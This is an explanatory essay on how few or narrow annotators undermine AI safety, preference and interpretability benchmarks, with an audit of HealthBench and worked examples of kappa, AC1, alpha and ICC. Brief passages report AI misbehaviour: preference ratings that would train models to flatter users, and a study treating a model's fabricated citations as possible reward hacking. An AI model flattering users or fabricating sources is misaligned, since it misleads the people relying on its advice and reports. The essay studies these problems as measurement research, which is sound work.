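# Thin human ground truth in safety and interpretability benchmarks

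## What human ground truth is and how it can be thin

A benchmark is a set of test cases with a rule for scoring how an AI system handles them. For arithmetic or chess, the rule can come from mathematics or the game itself. Benchmarks of safety (whether the system causes harm), alignment (whether it does what people want) and interpretability (what its internal parts do) mostly lack such a rule, so they rely on human judgment. A person might decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, choose the better of two replies, or describe what the sentences that activate one part of a network have in common. The judgments that a benchmark treats as correct are its human ground truth, and the people who give them are its annotators. A benchmark may have very few annotators, sometimes only two colleagues, even if it reports scores to a decimal place.

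These benchmarks need people because they involve value judgments. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes them as normative, whereas ordinary benchmarks are descriptive. For example, GPT-5 writes more coherently and knows more than GPT-2, but it may be less safe for that reason, since it could help somebody design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Measuring the two models can't settle how much that matters, so someone has to decide what counts as harm.

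Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, use "ground truth" to mean the true value of the concept behind a label. They point out that annotation would be unnecessary if that value were known for every item, and add that it may be unknown or contested, or that there may be no single true value. Human labels stand in for the true value. Language models now do much of the labelling, but developers still have to compare a model's labels with human labels to check whether they are right.

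### What annotators judge

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between responses, and often evaluate them the same way. Each item is a pair of responses to one prompt. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets of such preferences. In one of them, MultiPref, a prompt reads "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response lists factors to consider in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Four annotators say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

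Labels of harm concern a single response or conversation. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations of at most five turns in which a person tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each annotator answers a list of questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether its content could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm to individuals, groups or animals. The annotator can answer "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to each question, and a single "Yes" makes that annotator's overall verdict "unsafe".

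The remaining kind of reference is a judgment of what a model's internals mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions are about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The annotator sees ten such sentences and decides whether they share a pattern. Most people would say they share one related to songs.

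### From separate judgments to one label

In an invented example, five annotators, A to E, label four replies from a chatbot. Each reply goes to three of them, who mark it harmful (H) or safe (S).

| Reply | A | B | C | D | E | Majority vote | Share of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a painkiller dose for a child | H | H | | S | | harmful | 2/3 |
| Jokes about a politician's weight | | H | S | | H | harmful | 2/3 |
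| Declines to explain lock-picking | S | | S | S | | safe | 0 |
| Explains how to unlock a found phone | S | | | S | H | safe | 1/3 |

There are 4 items (N), with 3 ratings each (K), from a pool of 5 annotators (R). The designers combine each reply's row of ratings into a reference label, the one answer that the benchmark will treat as correct. A majority vote labels two of the four replies harmful, so the chatbot's harm rate is 50%. Averaging keeps the fraction of harmful ratings for each reply, so the same twelve judgments give a rate of 5 in 12, or 42%.

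Both rules discard the patterns in the annotators' columns. B and E called everything they read harmful, while C and D called nothing harmful. The joke was labelled harmful because B and E read it, and it might well have been labelled safe if it had gone to A, C and D. A reader can't learn this from the majority column alone and needs disaggregated data, which keep each annotator's judgment and identify who gave it.

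Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found very few public datasets with both many items and separate responses. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, they argue for treating reference data as an N × K matrix of responses, where common practice keeps a single column of aggregates. The two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied were originally released with only aggregated labels. The separate judgments came out later, with the support of the datasets' creators.

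Harvey and colleagues report that an aggregate of this kind is called a "silver label", while a "gold label" typically comes from an expert. Aggregation produces a label even when the annotators are far from consensus. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that take risky actions, three annotators labelled each item independently. Of the 243 items that the benchmark kept, 165 had unanimous labels, 67 had a majority, and 11 had three different labels. Reviewers then settled the open cases, so every item received a final label. The benchmark records the final labels separately from the individual ones, so users can still see where the annotators disagreed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that even board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach a reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and warns against treating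 the aggregate of such ratings as the truth.

### Four ways to be thin

Any of N, K and R can be too small, and a large pool can still be lopsided. Fixing one of these faults often does nothing for the others.

Human ground truth can be thin because it covers few items. To illustrate their own advice, Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of responses to adolescents in distress, with a language model as judge. They checked the judge against an expert on 30 responses, and the two agreed exactly on 23 (77%). The usual 95% interval runs from about 59% to 88%, so the judge could be rather good or rather poor. Adding annotators does not make up for having few items. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten annotators judged each sampled item, but there were only 20 items for each language and type of text. Each percentage is based on 200 ratings, but a single odd item can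 still move it by five points.

Human ground truth can be thin because each item has few ratings. Aroyo and colleagues give three to five annotators per conversation as the norm. Suppose 60% of potential raters would call a reply harmful. A majority of three randomly chosen raters would call it harmful 65% of the time, compared with 68% for five raters and about 98% for 101. With three raters, roughly one such reply in three therefore gets the label that most people would reject. Three ratings are plenty for a reply that nobody finds difficult, so the errors fall on contested items.

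Human ground truth can be thin because few people supplied it, even when the number of cases (N) is enormous and only the number of annotators (R) is tiny. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes 27,819 cases in which a system should allow, warn, review or refuse, and attributes the initial labels to two human annotators, who agreed on 86% of them. That many cases show very precisely how these two people judge, but give almost no information about how a third would. The number of annotators varies widely across other evaluation sets. *STABLEVAL* (2026) lists 65 for the human judgments in MT-Bench, a set of preferences between chatbot responses, and eight for ConvAbuse, a set of conversations with two chatbots.

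Human ground truth can be thin when all the raters come from one narrow group. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, two experts gave paired labels to 198 outputs. Both work in product operations in the internet industry. Their knowledge of mobile apps is a good reason to choose them, but they may also share a professional's sense of what ordinary users would tolerate. Adding a hundred of their colleagues would raise R from 2 to 102 without reducing that risk.

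Even a careful study can be thin in several of these ways. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used two annotators to label 120 episodes sampled from 2,160. One was a product manager at the researchers' own organisation who had played no part in designing the study. Neither annotator saw the output of any automated evaluator. Each episode received three labels, and the annotators disagreed about at least one label on 62 of the 120 episodes. They settled every disagreement in a meeting, but the released data include the labels from before it, so users can see where the annotators first disagreed.

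### Three thousand ratings, twice

In one project, 3 people each judge the same 1,000 replies. In another, 1,000 people each judge 3 replies, assigned so that every reply gets 3 ratings. Both projects have 1,000 replies (N), 3 ratings per reply (K) and 3,000 ratings in total, but the number of raters (R) is 3 in the first and 1,000 in the second.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement and splits it into four parts, Y = μ + β + ρ + σ. Here μ is the item's true value, and β is the error that comes from the item's difficulty, which affects everyone who reads it. The paper's example of a difficult sentence is "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where a reader may wonder whether the bird or the cage can talk. The term ρ is the annotator's stable tendency, such as strictness or a lack of medical knowledge, and σ is momentary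 noise from tiredness or distraction.

In both projects, the noise σ averages out over 3,000 ratings, but the tendency ρ averages out only over the number of annotators. Suppose some annotators are stricter than others, and the share of replies each one calls harmful has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across people. With three annotators, the choice of people alone gives the chatbot's measured harm rate a standard deviation of 10/√3, or about 5.8 points. With 1,000 annotators, the figure is 10/√1,000, or about 0.3 points. A chatbot that scores 20% with one group of three annotators could easily score 26% with another.

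Because all three annotators judged every reply, which is called a crossed design, we can compare them on identical material and see who is strict. If the same three judge two chatbots, their strictness shifts both scores in the same direction and largely cancels out of the comparison, although a preference for one chatbot's style does not. A pool of 1,000 annotators who each give three ratings reveals almost nothing about any one of them. A crossed design with a large pool combines the advantages of both, but it is expensive. DICES-350, the smaller part of the DICES data, is a rare example: 123 people each judged all 350 conversations, and 104 remained after the researchers removed those whose work looked careless. In the larger part, DICES-990, each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people, none of whom judged every conversation.

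Without the annotators' identities, the two projects' files have the same format, with 1,000 rows and three labels per row. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) note that standard evaluations often lack persistent identifiers for annotators. They resampled real datasets that have these identifiers and found that ignoring the fact that some items share annotators makes differences between models look more certain than they are.

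### Reliability and validity

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is whether other annotators would give the same label. Researchers usually summarise it with an agreement coefficient, which measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. They seldom check whether the same person would give the same label again next month, which is also part of reliability. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check.

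A label is valid if it captures what the designers meant it to. For benchmarks as a whole, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term construct validity, which means having measures that represent what matters about the phenomenon. Annotators who share a wrong assumption, or who misread an unclear instruction in the same way, will agree with one another and still be wrong. Because similar people tend to agree, a narrow pool of annotators is also hard to detect from its own labels.

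BERT's neuron 221 shows that annotators can judge reliably and still support a wrong explanation. Bolukbasi and colleagues did the annotating themselves, with two annotators for each set of ten top sentences. Of 25 sets from randomly chosen neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 20, neither did in 3, and they split on 2. By that measure the judgments were reliable. But the pattern for neuron 221 changed with the dataset. On Quora questions, the neuron seemed to respond to songs. On Wikipedia sentences, it responded most to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that open with a date. On sentences from novels, the top examples had people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or a pocket. Each pattern was clear, and they were unrelated. Random directions in the network's internal space, which don't correspond to neurons, looked just as meaningful,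 with both annotators finding a pattern in 27 of 33. The sample is small, and the annotators were agreeing that some pattern existed, which is easier than agreeing on what it was. Still, more annotators looking at the Quora questions would only have confirmed the songs, whereas a second dataset exposed the mistake. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) still recommends confirming an explanation on several datasets.

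Preferences can go wrong in the same way. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which a total of 1,604 participants got advice about conflicts with other people. Some got replies that took their side, and others got replies that did not. In both experiments, participants rated the replies that took their side about 9% higher in quality. Those replies also made them less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in the experiment with invented conflicts and by 10% in the one where they discussed their own. The experiments measured stated willingness, not whether participants later apologized. But the preference replicated across two groups of about 800 people, which is far stronger support than most preference datasets can offer. The ratings are a sound measure of what people like, but a developer who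 treats them as a measure of good advice will train a model to flatter its users.

Harm ratings depend heavily on what the annotator sees. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice on a seven-point scale, first without and then with a description of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the description lowered the rating of the same answers from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The drop may be a different size with human annotators, but they also cannot know who will act on a reply if they see only the reply. Ten of them could agree perfectly on a rating that is wrong for the actual user.

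Even a very large K doesn't settle which label is right. After the removals, DICES-350 has 104 ratings for every conversation, so for most of them a new sample of raters from the same population would give the same majority. Yet Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority differed from a trust-and-safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert had said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe". One side may be mistaken, or they may mean different things by "safe". Recruiting another hundred people from the same population would barely change the gap.

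## Tracing a benchmark score back to the people behind it

A published score rarely comes with the facts needed to judge how thin its human ground truth is. To find them, a reader has to check the paper, its appendix, the dataset's web page and sometimes the data files, and trace the labels from the people who gave them to the final score.

### The audit, step by step

Tracing a score starts with who the annotators were and how the developers recruited them. Authors usually describe this in a section on annotation or human evaluation, but *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% of the 284 papers it reviewed had all the details of their human evaluation in the appendix. If a paper describes no recruitment, its authors may have done the labelling themselves, knowing what result they hoped for. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues,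 2026) raises this possibility for studies that evaluate models, whose authors often don't say where their annotators came from.

The next step is to check whether the paper describes training, such as written guidelines, practice items or a pilot round. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, is a detailed example. It accounts for 141 physicians in three teams, and reports that the largest team had guideline training and a pilot round and that writing one case took 8 to 16 hours. When a paper doesn't mention training, low agreement is hard to interpret, because the annotators may have disagreed about the replies or about what the instructions meant.

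The next step is to find N, K and R. A phrase like "three annotators per item" gives K but not R, the total number of annotators. If the data files identify the annotators, counting the distinct identifiers gives R. If R can't be determined, the cautious assumption is that it equals K, its smallest possible value. The dataset's current page is worth checking as well as the original paper, because developers sometimes release the individual judgments later, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes of the preference dataset HelpSteer2.

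A reader can check whether the developers dropped disputed items by comparing the number they collected with the number they released, and by looking for words such as "filtered", "retained" or "high-agreement". If only the final number is available, the developers may have removed the hardest cases without reporting it. Some developers instead exclude annotators who are inconsistent with the others, which also removes disagreement from the record. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found three datasets whose creators did this.

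Tracing a score includes checking how the developers settled any remaining disagreements between annotators. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that used a simple majority, 27 that brought in extra annotators and 8 that held meetings. With two annotators or more than two possible labels, there may be no majority, and the rule for ties can shift the score. If every tie counts as harmful, for example, measured harm rates go up. If the developers report no rule, the contested labels may all come from one person.

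The next step is to find out what produces the final score. The evaluation section or the scoring code will show whether people or an automated judge label each new response. Yu and colleagues note that the "truth" that safety benchmarks approximate typically comes from an automated labeller or a language model. When an automated judge does the labelling, human labels support the score only to the extent that someone has checked the judge against them.

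The last step is to count the human labels in that check, the people who gave them and the cases of each kind. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect norms of research integrity, has a fairly thorough check. Two automated judges labelled 21,600 responses, and three annotators each labelled the same 997 of them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows what a small check can miss. An automated judge decided whether a model's citations were real, and it agreed with human labels 96% of the time. But 88% of the citations in that check were real and only six were fabricated, so a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. On another set, with 73 fabrications, the judge's weighted accuracy was 72%, still clearly above the 55% from always answering "real". The author gave all the human labels.

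*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that, of 49 healthcare studies that used automated judges, 13 used no human experts to validate the judge and another 21 used between one and four.

### HealthBench, from the physicians to the score

OpenAI's HealthBench measures how well models reply in conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for the conversations, each worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, a reply might gain points for advising emergency care or lose them for suggesting a dangerous dose. GPT-4.1 grades each reply against the criteria, and the score is the normalised sum of the points for the criteria the reply meets.

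Zheng and colleagues give the counts for the benchmark itself and compare them with their own. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the data used to check the judge, in which physicians decided whether a reply met a criterion. The score in the last row comes from OpenAI's comparison of seven models.

| Link in the chain | Count |
|---|---|
| Physicians who wrote criteria | 262 |
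| Conversations | 5,000 |
| Criteria | 48,562 (median of 11 per conversation) |
| Automated judge | 1 (GPT-4.1) |
| Physicians in the check of the judge | 186 of the 262 |
| Cases in the check (one reply and one criterion) | 29,511 |
| Physicians' judgments of those cases | 60,896 |
| Different criteria in the check | 34 |
| Published score of OpenAI's o3 model | 59.8% |

R is large, with 186 physicians in the check, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variance in the judgments. K is much smaller, since 94.1% of the cases were judged by exactly two physicians each. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall. When two physicians disagree, GPT-4.1 can match only one of them, so even an ideal judge could match only about 89% of the individual judgments.

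GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709 in the check, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of the truly met criteria that it finds. Macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". The averaging matters because physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. When physicians are scored against one another, they get between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. GPT-4.1's score is within that range, which makes GPT-4.1 a reasonable substitute for one more physician but doesn't show that it is right where physicians disagree.

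The bigger gap is in the criteria. Physicians checked the judge on 34 of the benchmark's 48,562 criteria, each applied to many replies, so the judge's accuracy on nearly all the criteria behind o3's 59.8% is extrapolated. Secondhand counts can make the check look larger than it was. The healthcare review lists HealthBench among the studies with the most experts validating the judge and puts the number at 262, but only 186 physicians took part in the check.

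An audit must also identify which version of the benchmark a score comes from. o3 scores 31.6% on HealthBench Hard, a more difficult subset. The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation, offers the subsets as separate tasks and lets users change the judge's system message, so two scores under the same name may not be comparable.

In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.4 beats doctors on it, even when the doctors have unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.4 also grades the answers, including its own, and the earlier check of GPT-4.1 does not cover GPT-5.4.

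*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the new benchmark's criteria with clinical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 (89%) had support in a guideline passage, and 28 contradicted the guideline. A language model did the matching, and the researchers inspected the matches by hand. A comparison like this can expose a mistaken criterion even if every physician on the project agreed with it.

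### How often researchers disclose these facts

Few papers give enough detail for an audit like this. Two reviews of language processing research counted how often authors report each fact. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of annotation tasks, including 1,901 tasks from 2022 to 2025. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 themselves.

| Fact reported | Kunilovskaya and colleagues (share of tasks) | Mei and colleagues (share of papers) |
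|---|---|---|
| Number of items (N) | 85% | 85% |
| Number of annotators (R) | 68% | 77% |
| Ratings per item (K) | 63% | – |
| Annotator training | 21% | – |
| Agreement measure | 42% | 46% |
| How disagreements were resolved | 24% | about 30% |

Both reviews include work with a single annotator, which explains some of the missing agreement figures. But Kunilovskaya and colleagues found papers by searching for terms such as "human evaluation", so the typical paper may disclose less than the ones they reviewed. They also warn that a missing detail does not prove the researchers skipped the step. Neither review is specific to safety or preference learning, although 26 of the papers Mei and colleagues read concern safety and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

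Mei and colleagues found a median of three annotators among the papers that reported the number. None of the 284 papers used a statistical calculation to decide how many items people should label.

Reporting is improving in some respects. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that R was available for 50% of tasks from 2018 to 2021 and 68% of later tasks, though K was available slightly less often in the later period. Authors who create a dataset disclose more than those who evaluate a model. So when a model's developers say little about the labels behind a score, the paper that introduced the dataset is often a better place to look.

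For safety benchmarks in particular, a 94% figure from Yu and colleagues' survey of 210 benchmarks can mislead. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), who interviewed five benchmark developers, describe it in *Between Rigor and Reality* as the share of benchmarks that disclosed uncertainty about their item labels. Yu and colleagues report more broadly that 198 of the 210 benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer, and they also count uncertainty about the evaluator, model stability and data sampling. A benchmark could be among the 198 without reporting any agreement figure or even its number of annotators. Yu and colleagues add that practical efforts to reduce uncertainty mostly rely on voting and agreement measures, but the 94% is not a count of the benchmarks that use them.

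### What happens when developers drop disputed items

Developers who want reliable labels sometimes keep only the items on which their annotators agreed. *Web(er) of Hate* counts nine datasets that discard disputed items, and Mei and colleagues also found this practice used for quality control. Discarding them raises the reported agreement even if the annotators are no more reliable.

In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100 replies. Everyone would call 80 of them safe. The other 20 are borderline, and half of all people would call each one harmful. Two annotators label all 100 independently. Of the borderline replies, they will typically both call 5 harmful, both call 5 safe and disagree on 10. The developers then drop the 10 replies on which the annotators disagree.

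| | All replies | After dropping splits |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 90 |
| Borderline replies | 20 | 10 |
| Agreement between the two annotators | 90% | 100% |
| Expected agreement between two new annotators | 90% | 94% |
| Average harm rate | 10% | 5.6% |

The filter created the perfect agreement. Ten borderline replies remain because the two annotators happened to give the same answer, and two new annotators would disagree on about half of them. The filter also makes the chatbot look almost twice as safe. A more cautious chatbot with only 4 borderline replies would go from a harm rate of 2% to 1%, so the gap between the two chatbots would shrink from 8 points to about 4.5. The chatbots differ only in their borderline replies, so removing some of those replies makes the benchmark worse at distinguishing them.

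Physicians had separately tagged many of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases with missing information or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medical question itself had no settled answer. Dropping every case on which physicians split would therefore remove about twice as large a share of the cases with missing or unclear information as of the other two groups. In those cases a good reply often asks the user a question before giving advice, so the filtered benchmark would test that skill less.

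HealthBench Consensus, another official subset, keeps a criterion for a conversation only if a majority of the physicians consulted agreed that it was appropriate there. In OpenAI's comparison, the seven models score between 32.0% and 59.8% on the full benchmark but between 82.6% and 92.8% on Consensus, so the spread falls from 28 points to 10. This filter may explain only part of this difference, since the criteria in the two sets also require different things.

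Whether a split among annotators is a fault depends on what the labels are for. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes guidelines meant to produce a single interpretation from guidelines meant to capture the diversity of human judgments. If the rule is that any real phone number counts as a privacy leak, a split probably means that one annotator missed the number, and correcting the label is better than losing the item. If the aim is to learn what people find harmful, the split is part of the result. In both cases, developers can show the effect of the filter by reporting the agreement and scores from before filtering and releasing the dropped items.

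## Measuring how far annotators agree

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to compute, but it rises whenever one label is common. Two annotators who each label a random 6% of replies harmful and the rest safe will agree on about 89% of the replies, because both mark most of them safe. Agreement coefficients correct for the agreement expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) surveys the coefficients used for language data, which differ largely in how they define chance.

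### Two annotators, two labels

The best-known coefficient is Cohen's kappa (κ), which dates from 1960. With P for the observed agreement and C for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that. To find C, the share of items on which they would agree by chance, let *a* and *b* be the shares that the two annotators call harmful. If their judgments were unrelated, they would agree on "harmful" for a share *ab* of the items and on "safe" for a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so C = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

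The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1 = (P − G) / (1 − G), which has the same form but a different chance term, G. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that annotators know the right label for some items and guess the rest, choosing either label with equal probability. Nobody can see which labels are guesses, so Gwet estimates how common they are from how evenly the labels divide. If *h* is the average share of items called harmful, the estimate is 4*h*(1 − *h*), which is 1 for an even division and close to 0 when nearly every label is the same. Random guesses match half the time, so G is half the estimate, or 2*h*(1 − *h*). With *q* categories, G is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the categories, divided by *q* − 1, where *p* is the share of labels in each category.

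In an invented example, two annotators judge 100 replies from a cautious chatbot and 100 from a reckless one.

| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 90 | 46 |
| Both say harmful | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first says harmful | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says harmful | 4 | 4 |
| Percentage agreement (P) | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement in kappa (C) | 0.887 | 0.500 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
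| Chance agreement in AC1 (G) | 0.113 | 0.500 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When harm is rare, each annotator calls 6 replies harmful. C is therefore 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. G is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. When harm is common, both chance terms are 0.5, so kappa and AC1 are equal.

### Why kappa and AC1 part

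Kappa measures how well the annotators agree on which replies are harmful, given how often each uses the label. In the rare-harm set, the second annotator agrees with 2 of the 6 harmful labels the first annotator gave, compared with 46 of 50 in the other set. AC1 stays close to the overall percentage agreement, and in the rare-harm set almost all of that agreement is on replies both annotators found safe.

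Gwet regards kappa's behaviour as a defect. In one of the paper's examples, two raters sort 125 people into two categories and agree on 94.4% of them. Yet Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but estimates chance agreement from the average of the two raters' rates, is −0.03, the opposite of what Gwet thinks intuition would suggest. In simulations where one category covered 95% of cases, Gwet's AC1 averaged within about 2% of the true reliability, while kappa underestimated it by between a third and 60%.

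Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that Gwet defined the "true" reliability with the same coin-tossing model that produces AC1, so AC1 could be expected to come closer. They also show that 2*h*(1 − *h*) is the rate at which two unrelated annotators would *disagree*, so it is odd to subtract it from agreement. In one of their cases, recast as harm labels, two annotators each call 10 of 100 replies harmful and never choose the same reply. They agree on 80% of the replies, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

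For harm labels, I think most users of a safety benchmark would agree with Vach and Gerke, because the rare category is the one those users care about.

In Gwet's example of 125 people, the two raters never agreed that anyone belonged to the rare category, which matters to anyone relying on them to find such people. In the rare-harm set above, annotators whose labels were unrelated would still have an AC1 of 0.87, so the observed 0.91 is only slightly better than chance.

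Gwet is right, though, that a low kappa doesn't necessarily mean the annotators were careless. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of harmful replies and 95% of safe replies correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the replies are harmful, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. At 1%, about five in six of their "harmful" labels are false alarms, even though the annotators are just as skilled. Because kappa depends on the mix of items, it is a poor way to compare annotators who labeled different mixes. Publishing the four counts, as in the table above, lets readers calculate either coefficient and see how often the annotators agreed on harm.

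In HealthBench, physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases. If both physicians in a pair answered "met" at the overall rate of 77%, chance agreement would be about 65% and kappa about 0.36.

### More annotators and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa works for exactly two annotators. Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two by counting matching pairs of ratings. If two of an item's three ratings are "harmful" and one is "safe", one of the three pairs matches, so the item's agreement is 1/3. P is the average of this figure over the items, and C is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all ratings. In the earlier invented example of four replies, the ratings split two to one on three replies and were unanimous on the fourth, so P is 0.5. With 5 of the 12 ratings "harmful", C is 0.514, and Fleiss's kappa is −0.03.

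The original formula needs the same number of ratings for every item. *Underperformance or Pluralism* (Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi, 2025) gives a version that allows the number to vary and drops items with fewer than two ratings.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) handles missing ratings from the start. It works with disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive text from documents, gives the formulas for two labels. An item with *m* ratings, of which *s* are "safe" and *t* are "harmful", contributes 2*st* / (*m* − 1). Dₒ is the sum of these contributions divided by *n*, the total number of ratings. Dₑ is 2*ST* / (*n*(*n* − 1)), where *S* and *T* are the totals of each label. The rare-harm set has 200 ratings, 12 of them "harmful". Its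 Dₒ is 16/200 = 0.080, its Dₑ is 0.113, and its alpha is 0.29.

With two annotators and no missing ratings, alpha is Scott's pi with a correction for small samples. James incorrectly describes it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa in this case. Kappa and alpha differ when one annotator is stricter. Suppose the first annotator calls 10 of 100 replies harmful, and the second calls those 10 and another 20 harmful. Kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own rate of harmful labels, whereas alpha uses their pooled rate and so counts the difference in strictness as disagreement.

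### Ratings on a scale

On a seven-point scale of harm, a 5 and a 6 are nearly the same judgment, but the coefficients above count them as full disagreement. Weighted kappa counts near misses between two annotators as partial agreement. Alpha can do the same for any number of annotators if it uses squared differences instead of a count of mismatches.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variance of the ratings into parts. For a crossed design, *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* defines the ICC for agreement as

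ICC = Vᵢ / (Vᵢ + Vₐ + Vₑ)

where Vᵢ is the variance between items, Vₐ the variance between annotators' average ratings, and Vₑ the remaining error. A version for consistency leaves out Vₐ. If one annotator rates five replies 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and another rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ICC for consistency is 1 and the ICC for agreement is 0.83. Consistency is enough for ranking the replies. If the benchmark counts every reply rated 4 or more as harmful, the first annotator finds three and the second finds two, so agreement matters.

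When different annotators rate each item, differences in their strictness can't be separated from other error, so the one-way ICC combines both in a single error term. With K ratings per item, let B be the mean square between items (K times the variance of the items' average ratings) and W the mean square within items (the average variance among one item's ratings). *Intraclass correlation*, a tutorial on the method, explains that B estimates K times the item variance plus the error variance, while W estimates the error variance alone. The ICC of a single rating is therefore estimated as (B − W) / (B + (K − 1)W).

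The rare-harm problem also affects rating scales. If nearly all the replies deserve about the same rating, Vᵢ is small and the ICC is low, even when the annotators' ratings are close. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports a mean alpha of 0.157 and a mean AC2 (the version of AC1 for ordered scales) of 0.764 on the same ratings of model outputs. For the coherence of justifications, 92% of the paired scores were within one point of each other, but the scores hardly distinguished one output from another, and alpha was −0.043.

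| Coefficient | Annotators | Labels | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Categories | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories | No |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered scale | No |
| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more | Categories | Only in a modified form |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories or scales | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Two or more | Categories (AC1), ordered scale (AC2) | Yes |
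| ICC | Two or more | Numerical scale | Yes, with a suitable model |

### How little 100 items can establish

An agreement coefficient is estimated from a sample, and the estimate can be very imprecise when harm is rare. Kappa's standard error is approximately √(P(1 − P)/N) / (1 − C). For the rare-harm set this is 0.027 / 0.113 = 0.24, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.18 to 0.76. This approximation treats C as fixed, though C also varies from sample to sample. A fuller formula, which Gwet reproduces from work by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, gives a standard error of 0.18 and an interval from −0.07 to 0.65. Under either formula, the data are consistent with anything from chance-level agreement to fairly good agreement.

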